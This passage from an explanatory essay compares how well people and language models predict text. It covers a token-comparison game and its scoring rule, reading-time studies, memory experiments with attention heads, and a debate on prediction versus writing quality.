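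That would take 50,000 comparisons for each passage, or 6 million for the 120 passages in the game. At the players' pace of about 15 seconds per comparison, this is 25,000 hours of work. Fortunately, a few likely tokens account for most of the sum. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which means drawing the likely tokens more often and then correcting for having done so. They drew the tokens from GPT-2-small, which gives each token x a probability g(x), and divided each ratio by g(x). Multiplying by g(y) as well keeps the terms close to 1 when the player and the model roughly agree:

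g(y)/h(y) ≈ average, over the sampled tokens x, of g(y)/g(x) × r(x).

This works because each token x turns up with probability g(x), which cancels the g(x) in the denominator. The average is therefore g(y) times the sum of all the ratios, which is g(y)/h(y). The logarithm of g(y)/h(y) is the player's surprisal minus the model's. Averaging this difference over many passages and adding GPT-2-small's known loss gives the player's loss.

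Suppose the passage ends "She put the kettle on the" and the next token is "stove", to which GPT-2-small gives a probability of 0.2. The model supplies three candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Sampled token | Model's probability | Player's answer for it, against "stove" | Ratio r | Term in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.2 | none needed | 1 | 1 |
| table | 0.1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.2/0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
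| fire | 0.05 | 50% | 1 | 0.2/0.05 × 1 = 4 |

When the model draws the real token, the website records the drawn and real tokens as equally likely without asking the player. The average of the three terms is 1.83, so the player's probability for "stove" is 0.2/1.83, or about 0.11. The player's surprisal is 3.2 bits and the model's is 2.3. Most of the difference comes from "fire", which the player rated as likely as "stove" but the model gave a quarter of the probability it gave "stove".

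### The scoring rule

Players knew that one of the two tokens came from a language model, and a clever player could use this in a way that distorts the estimate. Suppose a player gives "stove" a probability of 0.4 and "table" 0.1, and knows that GPT-2-small gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that "stove" is real and the model drew "table" is proportional to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The player should therefore be two-thirds sure of "stove", but the estimate requires an answer of 80%, which is the ratio of 0.4 to 0.1. By the same reasoning, a player who thought GPT-2-small imitated people perfectly would answer 50% every time, and the researchers would learn nothing about that player's own predictions.

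They solved this by multiplying each round's score by the model's probability for the real token. In the example, the weights of the two cases become 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the best answer is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.002), or 80%, as required. The best answer doesn't depend on what the player believes about the model, because the model's probabilities for both tokens appear in both weights and cancel.

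The rule rewards honest answers only from players who understand it, and some players told the researchers that they found it hard to understand. The instructions suggested playing as if the wrong token came at random from the whole vocabulary. The rule also gives players almost no reason to think carefully about surprising tokens, even though these add the most to the loss. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect, which arises because a confident right answer earns 2,000 times as many points if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.2 as it does if the model gave it 0.0001.

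### The result and how far to trust it

Fifty-four people took part, for $15 each. The analysis covers 1,640 comparisons, from 19 people who finished a set of 40 and 11 who finished a set of 80. The researchers scored GPT-2-small, GPT-2-medium and their own 14-million-parameter model on the same passages. People's loss was higher than the models' by much more than half a bit.

The original write-up gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. The researchers noted that their human perplexity didn't fit Shannon's range, which is equivalent to 7 to 60 per token, and they blamed features of the game that push the figure up. The human perplexity must therefore have been above 60, or 5.9 bits. Shlegeris and colleagues say that the models' figures were close to those of similar models on held-out text, where GPT-Neo-125M, which is about as big as GPT-2-small, had a perplexity of 29, or 4.9 bits.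 This suggests that people were worse than GPT-2-small by at least about one bit per token.

In the 2022 preprint, Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people were worse than even the tiny model at judging which of two tokens was more likely. In the 2024 version, they claim this only about GPT-2-small. They say in both versions that they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, and several weaknesses in the method explain why.

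A person is calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The loss estimate depends heavily on calibration, especially when the next token is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives the real token a probability of 0.9, nine of the ten sampled tokens are that same token, and the tenth is an absurd alternative with a probability of 0.01. If the player gives the absurd token 1%, their probability for the real one comes out at 0.91 and their surprisal at 0.14 bits. If they give it 10%, their probability for the real token falls to 0.47 and their surprisal rises to 1.08 bits. The player knew the right answer in both cases, but underconfidence added almost a bit to their loss in the second. Shlegeris and colleagues think poor calibration probably explains part of the high human perplexity.

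Counting the bits people lose to poor calibration is fair when estimating how well they would do at the task models train on, because models lose bits that way too. But that loss is a poor measure of whether people know which word comes next.

Players could choose from only 11 answers, so they couldn't say that one token was a thousand times as likely as another. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also rounded the models' answers, first to the same 11 values and then to five and to three. Coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity a lot but hardly raised the players'. The players' fine distinctions seem to have carried little information, so a more detailed scale probably wouldn't have helped them much.

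The calculation combines answers from different players as if they all had the same probabilities, so disagreement between players raises the estimated loss. Suppose one player finds "fire" nine times as likely as "stove", and another finds "stove" nine times as likely as "fire". Together they are evenly split, but the calculation averages 9 and 1/9 and treats people as finding "fire" 4.6 times as likely. Careless answers also raise the estimated loss. To check whether a few bad players were responsible for the gap, the researchers repeated the estimate 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players, and people still did worse than the models.

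**Missing rare tokens.** Suppose a player finds some token just as likely as the real one, but GPT-2-small gives it a probability of 0.001 and gives the real token 0.2. Drawing that token from the model adds 200 to the sum, but the chance of drawing it in ten samples is about 1%. The average is therefore usually too low, which makes the player's loss look smaller than it is.

The researchers measured this error on models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 samples per passage, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low, with the largest error for the tiny model, which is very different from GPT-2-small. The players' data had only 11 or 19 comparisons per passage, so the error for people could be larger. For GPT-2-small the error is zero, because every term in the average is exactly 1. This error may therefore make the true gap between people and GPT-2-small bigger than the estimate, though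 the other weaknesses may make it smaller.

Finally, 120 passages is a small sample, because the surprisal of a single token can range from near zero to more than ten bits. The error bars cover only this sampling uncertainty. The players also faced the same unfamiliar tokens as in the guessing game, but that mattered less here. Restricting the analysis to the 84 passages where the real token was a whole word didn't change the conclusion, whereas a similar filter had considerably narrowed the gap in top-1 accuracy.

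The experiment is good evidence that people do badly when they have to assign probabilities to tokens, but it gives only a rough idea of how badly. The evidence is more convincing because people also did worse than the models in the guessing game, which requires no probabilities.

### Where the perplexity of 12 comes from

Some people believe that humans predict text far better than this because of a claim that human perplexity is about 12. Steve Omohundro included the claim in a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, next to a perplexity of 20.5 for the model. The comparison suggests that people were much better than GPT-3 at the task it was trained on.

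Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 paper by Shen and others, in which participants rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) and made no predictions. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings into a score by dividing the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They plotted the scores of several language models against the models' perplexities and fitted a cubic curve. They then extended the curve to the score for human text and read off the perplexity there.

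The best model in the plot was a small neural network of a kind used before GPT-2, and the human score was far beyond it. A cubic curve is unreliable so far from the data. For example, y = x and y = x + 0.01x(x − 1)(x − 2) are hard to distinguish using data from x = 0 to x = 3, where they differ by at most 0.06, but at x = 10 they give 10 and 17.2.

Even a perfect curve would have given the perplexity a model needs before its sentences look human to readers, which is different from a person's own perplexity. GPT-2-small writes much worse than people do but still seems to predict better, so the quality of someone's writing is a poor guide to their perplexity.

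Omohundro's comparison also mixed two collections of text, but Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a minor problem because GPT-2 scores about the same on both. Both numbers are perplexities per word, so they aren't comparable with perplexities per token.

The letter games also make the figure of 12 look implausible. A perplexity of 12 is 3.6 bits per word, or 0.65 bits per character, since an English word has about 4.5 letters and a space. The best of Cover and King's bettors had a loss twice as high, even with four minutes for each letter.

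### People's figures beside models'

In 2019, Ren and colleagues could already cite a neural language model, Transformer-XL, with a lower loss than any of their human estimates. Its loss was 1.08 bits per character on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text that contains only Shannon's 27 symbols. The table lists this loss with the human figures and converts each to an approximate perplexity per token, assuming 4.5 characters per token.

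| | Bits per character | Perplexity per token | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.6 to 1.3 | 7 to 60 | Bounds on the entropy of the text |
| Cover and King, 12 individuals | 1.29 to 1.90 | 56 to 375 | Loss of each person |
| Cover and King, bets combined | 1.25 | 49 | Loss of the group |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | 1.41 | 81 | Upper bound on the entropy |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | 45 | Upper bound on the entropy |
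| Transformer-XL | 1.08 | 29 | Loss of a model |

Only the bettors' individual figures are directly comparable with a model's loss. They are reasonably consistent with the results of the token game, since most individuals would have a perplexity above 60. Shannon's lower figures don't contradict this, because they estimate how predictable the text is, not how well anyone predicted it.

A predictor's loss, whether a person's or a model's, is also an upper bound on the entropy of the text it predicted. Shannon used people because they were the best predictors of English available in 1951. Transformer-XL's 1.08 bits per character is a tighter bound than any from human predictors, but it applies only to Wikipedia text.

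The rest of the comparison is uncertain because the texts differed. The people predicted a biography, a psychology book and newspaper sentences. A recurrent neural network, an older type of model, predicted the same biography passage as Cover and King's bettors. After adapting to the rest of the book, it lost 1.31 bits per letter. The best bettor lost 1.29 and the average bettor about 1.6, so the model did about as well as the best bettor and much better than the average one.

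Base models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-J, from 2021, had a perplexity of 12.5 per token on held-out text from the Pile, which is very roughly 0.8 bits per character, and current base models presumably have a lower loss. Even the best bettors, with hours to think and the whole book to consult, would be about half a bit per character behind GPT-J, or roughly two bits per token.

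## Why models predict better: reading times and memory

A commenter on the 2022 post by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues objected to the token game because people's brains may predict text much better than people can show by typing guesses. If so, the gap comes from how people report their predictions; otherwise, the models must have some real advantage in prediction.

The commenter thought that neuroscience had more or less established this hidden predictor, based on a theory called predictive coding. In *Language Models*, Antonello calls predictive coding one of the most prominent theories of how the brain learns, but treats the question as open. Brain recordings seem to contain signals of words a person hasn't heard yet, and Antonello warns that these signals may come from the statistics of language. For example, "butter" often follows "peanut", so brain activity that reflects only "peanut"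 would help a researcher guess that "butter" is next, even if the brain had predicted nothing.

Reading speed offers another way to look for hidden predictions. People read predictable words faster, and they do so without deciding or reporting anything.

### How researchers fit surprisal to reading times

Researchers time readers in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the time between presses is the reading time. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Some measures also include the time a reader spends looking back at earlier words before moving on.

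The researchers then calculate a model's surprisal for every word and check how well it predicts the times. Long words and rare words take longer to read anyway, so they have to account for these effects first. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, used a regression, a formula whose coefficients a computer adjusts to fit the data. In simplified form, it is

reading time = reader's usual time + a × length + b × position in the sentence + c × rarity + d × surprisal.

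Suppose a reader's habits and the word's length, position and rarity give a baseline of 240 milliseconds for "stove", and d is 5 milliseconds per bit (both numbers are invented). If the model gives "stove" a surprisal of 2 bits, the predicted time is 250 milliseconds. If its surprisal is 10 bits in another sentence, the predicted time is 290 milliseconds.

To score the surprisals, the researchers calculate how probable the observed reading times are under the formula with and without the surprisal term. The fit is how much the term increases the logarithm of that probability. Nair and Oh split the data into ten parts and scored each part with coefficients estimated from the other nine, so that the formula couldn't score higher by matching chance patterns in the data it was scored on.

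A model can fit reading times well without being as good or as bad a predictor as the reader, because the coefficient d stretches or shrinks all the surprisals together. Suppose we somehow knew a reader's own surprisals for three words of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", and compared them with those of two models:

| Word | Reader | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
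| city | 4 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Tupelo | 12 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| Average | 5.7 bits | 2.8 bits | 2 bits |

Both models predict much better than the reader. Model A would still fit the reading times as well as the reader's own surprisals do, because doubling d makes up for the difference. No value of d makes Model B fit, because it predicts that the reader will read "Tupelo" quickly. A poor fit therefore means that a model's surprisals follow a different pattern from readers' difficulties, but it doesn't directly show whose average surprisal is lower.

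### Better predictors with a worse fit

In early studies, neural language models predicted the next word better than n-gram models did, and they also fitted reading times better. Among neural models, those that gave higher probabilities to the words that came next fitted better still. This suggested that a perfect predictor might also be the best model of a reader.

Studies from around 2022 onwards, which used larger models and much more training text, found the opposite. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced both results in one analysis. They fitted surprisals from many models, including some of the same size trained on different amounts of text, to two sets of reading times, one from self-paced reading of stories and expository articles and one from eye tracking of newspaper editorials. In both, the fit improved as the models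 became better predictors, up to a point, and then got worse. The early studies had tested models below that point, and the later studies had tested models above it.

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had described the downward part in two papers in 2023. One showed that larger models fitted reading times worse than smaller ones. The other compared models at different stages of training, and most of them fitted best after about two billion tokens.

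Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. The two billion tokens that gave the best fit are at least ten times that amount, but Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, trained on thousands of times more, up to 15 trillion words.

Oh and Linzen conclude that words are more predictable to current models than to readers. The misfit with reading times is concentrated on words that a well-informed predictor would get right, such as names, which supports their conclusion.

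### What this means for the hidden predictor

Strong models' surprisals don't fit reading times best, as they should if the brain contained a predictor like GPT-3 and used it in reading. This counts against the commenter's idea that people silently predict about as well as current models. The readers also had no game to learn, so the complaint about unfamiliar keyboards and rules doesn't apply.

The evidence isn't decisive, because reading involves more than prediction. A reader has to recognize each word and connect it to the rest of the sentence, and a name like "Tupelo" may slow someone down even when they were expecting it. The regression accounts for a word's length and rarity, but only roughly.

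Readers slow down severely when they discover that a sentence has misled them, while models' surprisals imply only mild difficulty. In "The old man the boat", for example, most people first take "the old man" to be a person and have to start again when they reach "the boat", because "man" is the verb. Oh and Linzen suggest that models have enough memory to keep several possible structures open at once. But rebuilding a sentence may take time however probable its next word was, in which case the mismatch has nothing to do with prediction.

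Reading times can't give a person's loss either. As the example with Tupelo showed, the regression can't distinguish a reader with an average surprisal of 5.7 bits from one with 2.8 if the pattern is the same. This method would also miss a predictor in the brain that had no effect on reading speed, although it's hard to see what such a predictor would be for.

### Do people's own answers fit better?

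Nair and Oh tested whether people's answers in a cloze task predict other people's reading times better than a model does. They used four collections of English sentences and paragraphs for which some people had supplied cloze answers and others had supplied reading times.

One collection has 216 sets of three sentences, in which the same word follows three different beginnings. In one set, "glasses" follows "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". On average, about 91% of people gave the word after the most helpful beginning, 20% after the middle one and 1% after the least helpful. In another collection, 478 people guessed words in 55 short paragraphs from news, science magazines and fiction, giving about 40 answers for each word.

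The researchers took six sets of reading times from these collections and compared cloze surprisal with surprisal from GPT-2-small. On four of the six, adding GPT-2's surprisal to a regression that already contained cloze surprisal improved the fit, but adding cloze surprisal to one that already contained GPT-2's did not. Neither measure predicted the other two sets well, both of which came from self-paced reading.

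Part of the reason small models predict people's reading better than people do is arithmetic. If nobody among 40 people gives the word that really came next, its cloze probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. Nair and Oh therefore added 1 to the count of every word and 200 to the total number of answers. A word that nobody gave then has a probability of 1/240, or 7.9 bits, and a word that all 40 people gave has 41/240, or 2.5 bits. Every word's surprisal has to fall between these two values, and all the words that nobody gave get the same surprisal, however odd or reasonable they were. After "I purchased a", neither "banana" nor "cassowary" would be likely to come up among 40 answers, but "cassowary" is much more surprising. Oh and Linzen estimate that comparing two such unlikely words reliably would take many millions of participants.

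Nair and Oh tried to find out why GPT-2 predicts reading times better than human answers do. They took away one of GPT-2's abilities at a time. For example, they drew as many words from GPT-2 as there had been human answers for each blank, and calculated its probabilities by counting those words. If these coarser probabilities predicted reading times less well, GPT-2's fine distinctions between probabilities must have been helping. They found evidence that GPT-2 benefits from these distinctions, from separating words with similar meanings, and from giving accurate probabilities to rare words.

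This partly supports the commenter. Each person in a cloze task gives one considered answer, while reading speed seems to reflect finer expectations that the answer doesn't reveal. Nair and Oh also point out that producing a word at leisure may involve different mental processes from predicting words rapidly while reading. But part of the problem is that 40 answers are too few, and asking more people would help with that even if they all guessed deliberately.

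Whether researchers use probability or surprisal can change what they conclude about reading. If reading time depends directly on probability, raising a word's probability from 20% to 91% should speed up reading almost four times as much as raising it from 1% to 20%. If reading time depends on surprisal, the increase from 1% to 20% should have about twice the effect of the increase from 20% to 91%. Nair and Oh found that converting cloze probabilities to surprisal greatly improved the fit, from about 92 to 150 on their scale.

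Models and people also agree less about unlikely answers than about likely ones. Jacobs and McCarthy reported this in 2020, and *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) found it again with 3,085 incomplete sentences. For example, people completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". Three small models, including GPT-2-small, gave higher probabilities to the answers that more people gave, but the best correlation was only 0.45, and the match was looser for the rarer answers. The small number of answers may again explain part of this, because a word that 1% of people would give can easily turn up three times in a hundred answers, or not at all.

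Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also tracked the probabilities through the models' layers, the successive stages of calculation inside a network. The models reached similar final predictions in quite different ways. The team warns researchers against treating one model's surprisal as interchangeable with another's. This is a reason to trust the curve Oh and Linzen found across many models more than a result from any single one.

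### Long-term memory

Oh and Linzen give two reasons why models predict better than readers. The first is that models remember much more of what they have been trained on. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict "Tupelo", and many people who once read that fact have forgotten it. The fact probably appears many times in a model's training text, which includes a great deal of factual writing such as Wikipedia. In one of their examples, the next word was the surname of the astronomer Carrington, and Llama 3 gave high probabilities to several astronomers' names, including Carrington.

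They think the same advantage extends to wording. Most readers know "spill the beans", but a model can learn set phrases from many dialects and kinds of writing. Models can also reproduce some long passages word for word, sometimes after only a handful of exposures. Most people couldn't recite the Declaration of Independence, however often they had come across it.

Oh and Linzen call the evidence for this explanation "preliminary correlational evidence", and it comes in three parts:

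- Proper names surprise models much less than they seem to surprise readers, and the mismatch is worse for larger models.
- Models that have trained on less text fit reading times better.
- When models train on some biology or physics textbooks, they fit the reading times of people who know the subject better, but too much of this training makes the fit worse again.

The names are the most specific evidence, but readers may linger on names for reasons unrelated to failing to predict them. Training on less text is a less specific test. Past the peak of the curve, worse predictors generally fit better, so almost any handicap might improve a strong model's fit, whether or not it resembles a human limitation. The textbook result is harder to dismiss, because the fit first improved and then declined as the model learned more of one particular kind of knowledge.

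Names alone probably can't account for the gap between people and the model. If two tokens in every hundred belong to names that the model has learned and the reader hasn't, and the model saves 8 bits on each, it saves an average of 0.16 bits per token. People's loss in the comparison game was higher than GPT-2-small's by about one bit or more.

Small models are also poor at remembering facts. GPT-Neo-125M beat all 60 players in the token game, yet its 125 million parameters can't store more than a small part of an encyclopedia's contents. It also scored no better on passages from its training text than on other text, so it wasn't reciting them. Factual memory is a convincing explanation of why large models' predictions have moved further from readers' expectations. For the smallest models that beat people, the lead seems more likely to come from familiarity with common wording, which takes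 much less room to store and helps with many more tokens.

### Exact recall of the text so far

The other advantage is short-term memory. A person who reads a novel remembers roughly what has happened and forgets most of the words. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, keeps a representation of every earlier token in its context, and these representations don't fade. The context can be tens of thousands of words long, or even millions.

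Exact recall of earlier text helps a model predict because writers repeat themselves. Once a character in a long Russian novel has appeared, the name is likely to come back, and a model can retrieve its exact spelling from hundreds of pages earlier if those pages are in its context. A reader might remember only that the name began with "R".

Models also seem less likely than people to confuse the words they have stored. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out who ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate". Models' surprisals don't predict this slowdown properly. People are also more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they mistake "table", which is close to the verb, for its subject.

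Oh and Linzen cite several studies that limited models' memory. Some made the model attend more to recent words, and one gave it only the last few words as input. The fit to reading times improved, although Oh and Linzen also cite a study that complicates this result. These experiments raise the same doubt as the ones with less training text, because a model with less access to earlier words also predicts worse.

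Exact recall can't explain much of the gap in the comparison game, because the passages were at most 120 tokens long and players could look back at anything they had forgotten. Recall should matter more for long texts and for experiments in which words disappear as people read.

### A passage repeated up to four times

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested short-term memory directly by having people and GPT-2-small predict words in repeating text. They took five extracts of 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each one two, three or four times in a row.

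The 100 participants, recruited online, saw one word at a time for 0.4 seconds each, so a 65-word extract took 26 seconds plus answering time. About every 13 words, the display stopped, showed the previous ten words and gave the participant ten seconds to type the next one. Anyone who got it wrong saw the right word before going on. Participants knew that the text would repeat, but not where, and they earned a bonus for good answers.

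The researchers trained GPT-2-small further on other stories of the same kind so that it predicted whole words. This avoided the unfamiliar tokens that had troubled players of the token game. They compared the share of people who got each word right with the model's accuracy on that word.

On first reading, people and the model were about equally accurate, and they were accurate on the same words. In one extract, the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People got somewhat better each time, while the model was nearly perfect after seeing the text once.

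The drop in the correlation is weak evidence of a difference in memory. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a model that gets almost every word right has scores that hardly vary. Its correlation with people would have fallen close to zero even if people's pattern of successes had stayed the same. The difference in accuracy is better evidence. Half a minute after reading a passage, people still got many of its words wrong, although they knew that repetitions were coming.

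Vaidya and colleagues traced the model's recall to its attention heads. For each word, an attention head, which is a part of the network, assigns weights to the earlier words and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. GPT-2-small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Some heads, known as induction heads, do something like copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability the model gives to the word that followed it.

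When a 65-word extract repeats, the word that followed the current word last time is 64 places back. During the third presentation, another copy of that word is 129 places back. Some attention heads in the sixth layer put much of their weight on exactly these positions. This copying pattern appeared abruptly in that layer and continued through the remaining ones.

The researchers then tried to make the model forget more as people do. Before an attention head's scores become weights, they added a number to the score of each earlier word, depending on its distance k:

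added score = α × k^(−exp(β)).

This is a power law, a curve that drops quickly at first and then levels off, as human memory does in many experiments. Each head had its own α and β. In an example from the paper, α is 0.373 and β is 0.0049, which makes the formula close to 0.373/k. The previous word then gets an extra score of about 0.37, which multiplies its weight by 1.45 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A word 64 places back gets an extra 0.006, which barely raises its weight, so its weight falls after rescaling.

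A computer adjusted α and β for the 12 heads of the sixth layer until the model's accuracies on one extract were as close as possible to people's. The researchers then tested the adjusted model on the other four extracts. Its answers on first presentation changed little, and its accuracy on later presentations moved closer to people's. On words from the training extract that were left out of the adjustment, the average squared difference between the model's accuracy and people's fell by 40%.

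Changing 24 numbers in one layer was enough to make the model's memory noticeably more like a human's. It also raised the model's perplexity on other text, most of all when the researchers changed the middle layers. The heads that copy must therefore help with ordinary text too, where names and phrases recur even if whole paragraphs don't. But the bias also weakened other uses of distant words, so we can't attribute the whole increase to lost copying.

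On the first presentation, before anything had repeated, people answering in whole words predicted about as well as GPT-2-small, which is about the size of the model that beat every player of the token game. This agrees with Roger's later doubts about GPT-2-small and with the narrower gap on whole words. The podcast experiment suggested that spoken stories also suit people better than web pages do.

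The five extracts total at most 500 words, though, so a lead of a few points for either side could easily go unnoticed. GPT-2-small had an advantage from its extra training on similar stories, and people had one because the extracts were too short for a model's long memory to help much on a first reading. We also can't infer anything from the tie about models with a billion parameters or more, which predict better than GPT-2-small.

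## Predicting text and producing it are different tasks

People reading transcripts of spoken stories for the first time guessed words about as well as GPT-2-small. But GPT-2-small can't keep its own stories coherent for long, and it does badly on most tests that count right answers.

### How small base models score on tasks

Shlegeris and colleagues mention MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, as a test on which some people still beat language models. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published MATH in 2021, trained GPT-2 on worked solutions, but even the largest version solved only about 7% of new problems. They also gave the problems to a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics and to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

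Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday scene and gives four possible endings, only one of which is sensible. Random guessing scores 25%. A model takes the test by predicting text, and its answer is the ending to which it gives the highest average probability per token.

LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It includes only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

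| Test | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | About 31% (GPT-2-small), 51% (largest version) | About 96% |
| MATH | About 7% (largest version) | About 40% (the student), 90% (the medallist) |
| LAMBADA, perplexity on the last word | 8.6 (largest version) | About 1 to 2 |

The human figure for LAMBADA is the weakest of these. OpenAI gave it without a source, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was an educated guess from how the test was built. People were also bound to do well, because the test's makers threw out the passages that people failed. Still, LAMBADA tests next-word prediction, and GPT-3, which was 27 points more accurate than the players of the token game, had a perplexity of 3 on it. People seem to predict well when the next word depends on following a whole passage.

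These scores are old. GPT-4 got about 95% on HellaSwag in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% of a sample of 500 MATH problems, more than the medallist scored on the test. In their abstract, Shlegeris and colleagues describe models as subhuman at answering questions and writing code, which is no longer true of the best ones. By late 2026, the strongest models match or beat skilled people on many tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. People still seem to have their clearest lead in long, open-ended work, such as completing a research project.

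The strongest models are also ahead at prediction, as Oh and Linzen point out, so the mismatch between prediction and capability is now found mostly in small base models. It still matters because it shows that a system can beat people at prediction without being very capable.

### One good continuation or all of them

Suppose that after "She put the kettle on the", people write "stove", "hob", "burner" and "counter" equally often. A writer who always thinks of "stove" first produces a good sentence every time. If that writer has to predict what other people wrote, and gives "stove" 70% and the other words 10% each, their average loss is 2.6 bits. A perfect predictor would give each word 25% and average 2 bits. The extra 0.6 bits come from misjudging how often people choose each word, not from misunderstanding the sentence.

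At the end of their 2022 post, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues attributed the mismatch to limited capacity. A model that imitates human text has to use some of its capacity on details that help it guess the next token but that readers ignore when judging coherence, such as whether the author prefers "but" or "however". A model trained only to write coherently could use all its capacity to continue a text in one reasonable way, so it should write better than an imitator with the same number of parameters, but predict worse.

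Shlegeris and colleagues didn't test this claim by training two such models. Post-training is the closest thing to a test, since it rewards good answers rather than good predictions. But developers start post-training from a base model, which suggests that learning to predict teaches a great deal that is useful for writing. Shlegeris and colleagues accept this, though they think next-token prediction is probably an inefficient way to learn useful skills from a given amount of text. They still consider it the best first stage of training because text is so cheap.

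Their account explains how people can write well but predict badly. It is less useful for explaining why GPT-2 does the opposite, which was the main subject of an argument in the comments on the post.

### The exchange between Barnett and Shah

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, objected to the post's claim that models are "wildly superhuman at language modeling". He wrote that if engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating human players, people would call it human-level once it played as well as a human, even if it had long been better than people at predicting an expert's next muscle movement. He suggested measuring a model by whether a judge can tell long text it generates from real text.

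One of the post's authors answered that they wanted to compare people and models on the task that models train on. Barnett replied that the real task is to model whole texts, and that developers predict one token at a time only because it is convenient. He then argued that people are better at this real task:

1. The true distribution of text is the distribution of what people write.
2. An article by a human expert is therefore likely to have a fairly high probability under it.
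3. A model's article soon contains something that no person would write, so its probability is extremely low.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was a point about producing text, whereas language modelling means giving the right probabilities to all existing text. The log probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a model that is better token by token is also better on long texts. He compared modelling text to playing someone else's music, and producing it to composing new music.

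He also objected to Barnett's standard. If the task is to produce text just like X's, then by definition no AI could do it better than X.

### A better predictor that writes worse

Both arguments can be checked on an invented text in which four tokens are acceptable at every position and people use them equally often. The person gives their favourite 70% and the others 10% each, as with the kettle. The model gives each of the four 24.75% and the remaining 1% to blunders, tokens that nobody would write there. Each then writes 200 tokens by drawing from their own probabilities.

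| | Loss on text by other people | Chance of writing 200 tokens without a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 2.00 bits per token | 100% |
| Model | 2.01 bits per token | 13% |
| Person | 2.62 bits per token | 100% |

Shah is right about the loss. The model's lead of 0.61 bits per token adds up to 121 bits over a 200-token text written by someone else, so the model gives that text a probability 2^121 times as high as the person does. The total lead grows with the length of the text.

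Barnett is right about the writing. The model makes at least one blunder in 87% of its texts, and a reader can spot the model from that alone. The 1% of probability it puts on blunders adds only 0.0145 bits per token to its loss, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to what people wrote and hardly at all on what it might have written instead.

Reducible loss, the loss above the entropy, is D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of real text and Q is the predictor's. It is an average over texts that people write. Barnett's complaint is about D(Q‖P), the average of log2(Q/P) over texts that the predictor writes. D(P‖Q) is 0.62 bits per token for the person and 0.0145 for the model. D(Q‖P) is 0.64 bits per token for the person but infinite for the model, because P gives its blunders zero probability. Shah anticipated this and called it a sign of a bad definition, since a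 single impossible token would rule out a model permanently. Real people do blunder occasionally, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

Shah's claim that people are best by definition is strictly true only when they imitate their own writing. The person in the example doesn't perfectly imitate people in general, because they use their favourite token about 14 times in every 20, while other people's writing would contain it 5 times. Shah similarly wrote that a judge who could learn over time would start to recognize his style, and he couldn't pass as a random writer on the internet.

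How well a writer does therefore depends heavily on the judge. Human readers notice an incoherent sentence but don't count how often a writer uses each word, which favours human writers. A computer program is better at counting. When a model writes, developers often let it choose only among its likeliest tokens. In the example, limiting the model to its top four would remove every blunder. This makes generated text more convincing to readers, but it also leaves statistical traces that programs can easily detect. In prediction, the same limit would make the loss infinite at the first token outside it, and real text contains such rare tokens.

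Barnett also warned against using another language model as the judge, since it might share the writer's weaknesses and favour its text. The main method for detecting machine-generated text relies on a similar tendency. It assumes that a model used as a detector should assign a higher probability to machine text than to human text, which Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) call the "likelihood hypothesis" in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They later qualify this hypothesis, but insofar as it holds, a high probability from a model is better evidence that a machine wrote the text than that the text is good.

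A judge who sees only one text can miss a fault in the distribution it came from. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin point out that each answer from a model may be good while the answers as a whole are unsatisfactory. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, "7" is a good answer, and the problem shows only over repeated requests, when the model answers "7" nine times out of ten.

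Shah proposed a way to score people without judges. A person continues a real passage, and researchers count how often the continuation matches the real one and convert the match rate to a perplexity. Long continuations almost never match, so he suggested shortening them to one token, which makes the task similar to the token game again.

The average match rate isn't enough to calculate loss. In the example, the person's token matches the real one 25% of the time and the model's 24.75% of the time, so the person scores slightly higher despite having a much higher loss. To recover the loss, researchers would have to estimate the probability of the real token separately for each passage and take the logarithm before averaging, which requires many answers to each passage, as in a cloze task.

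### When a low loss does guarantee good writing

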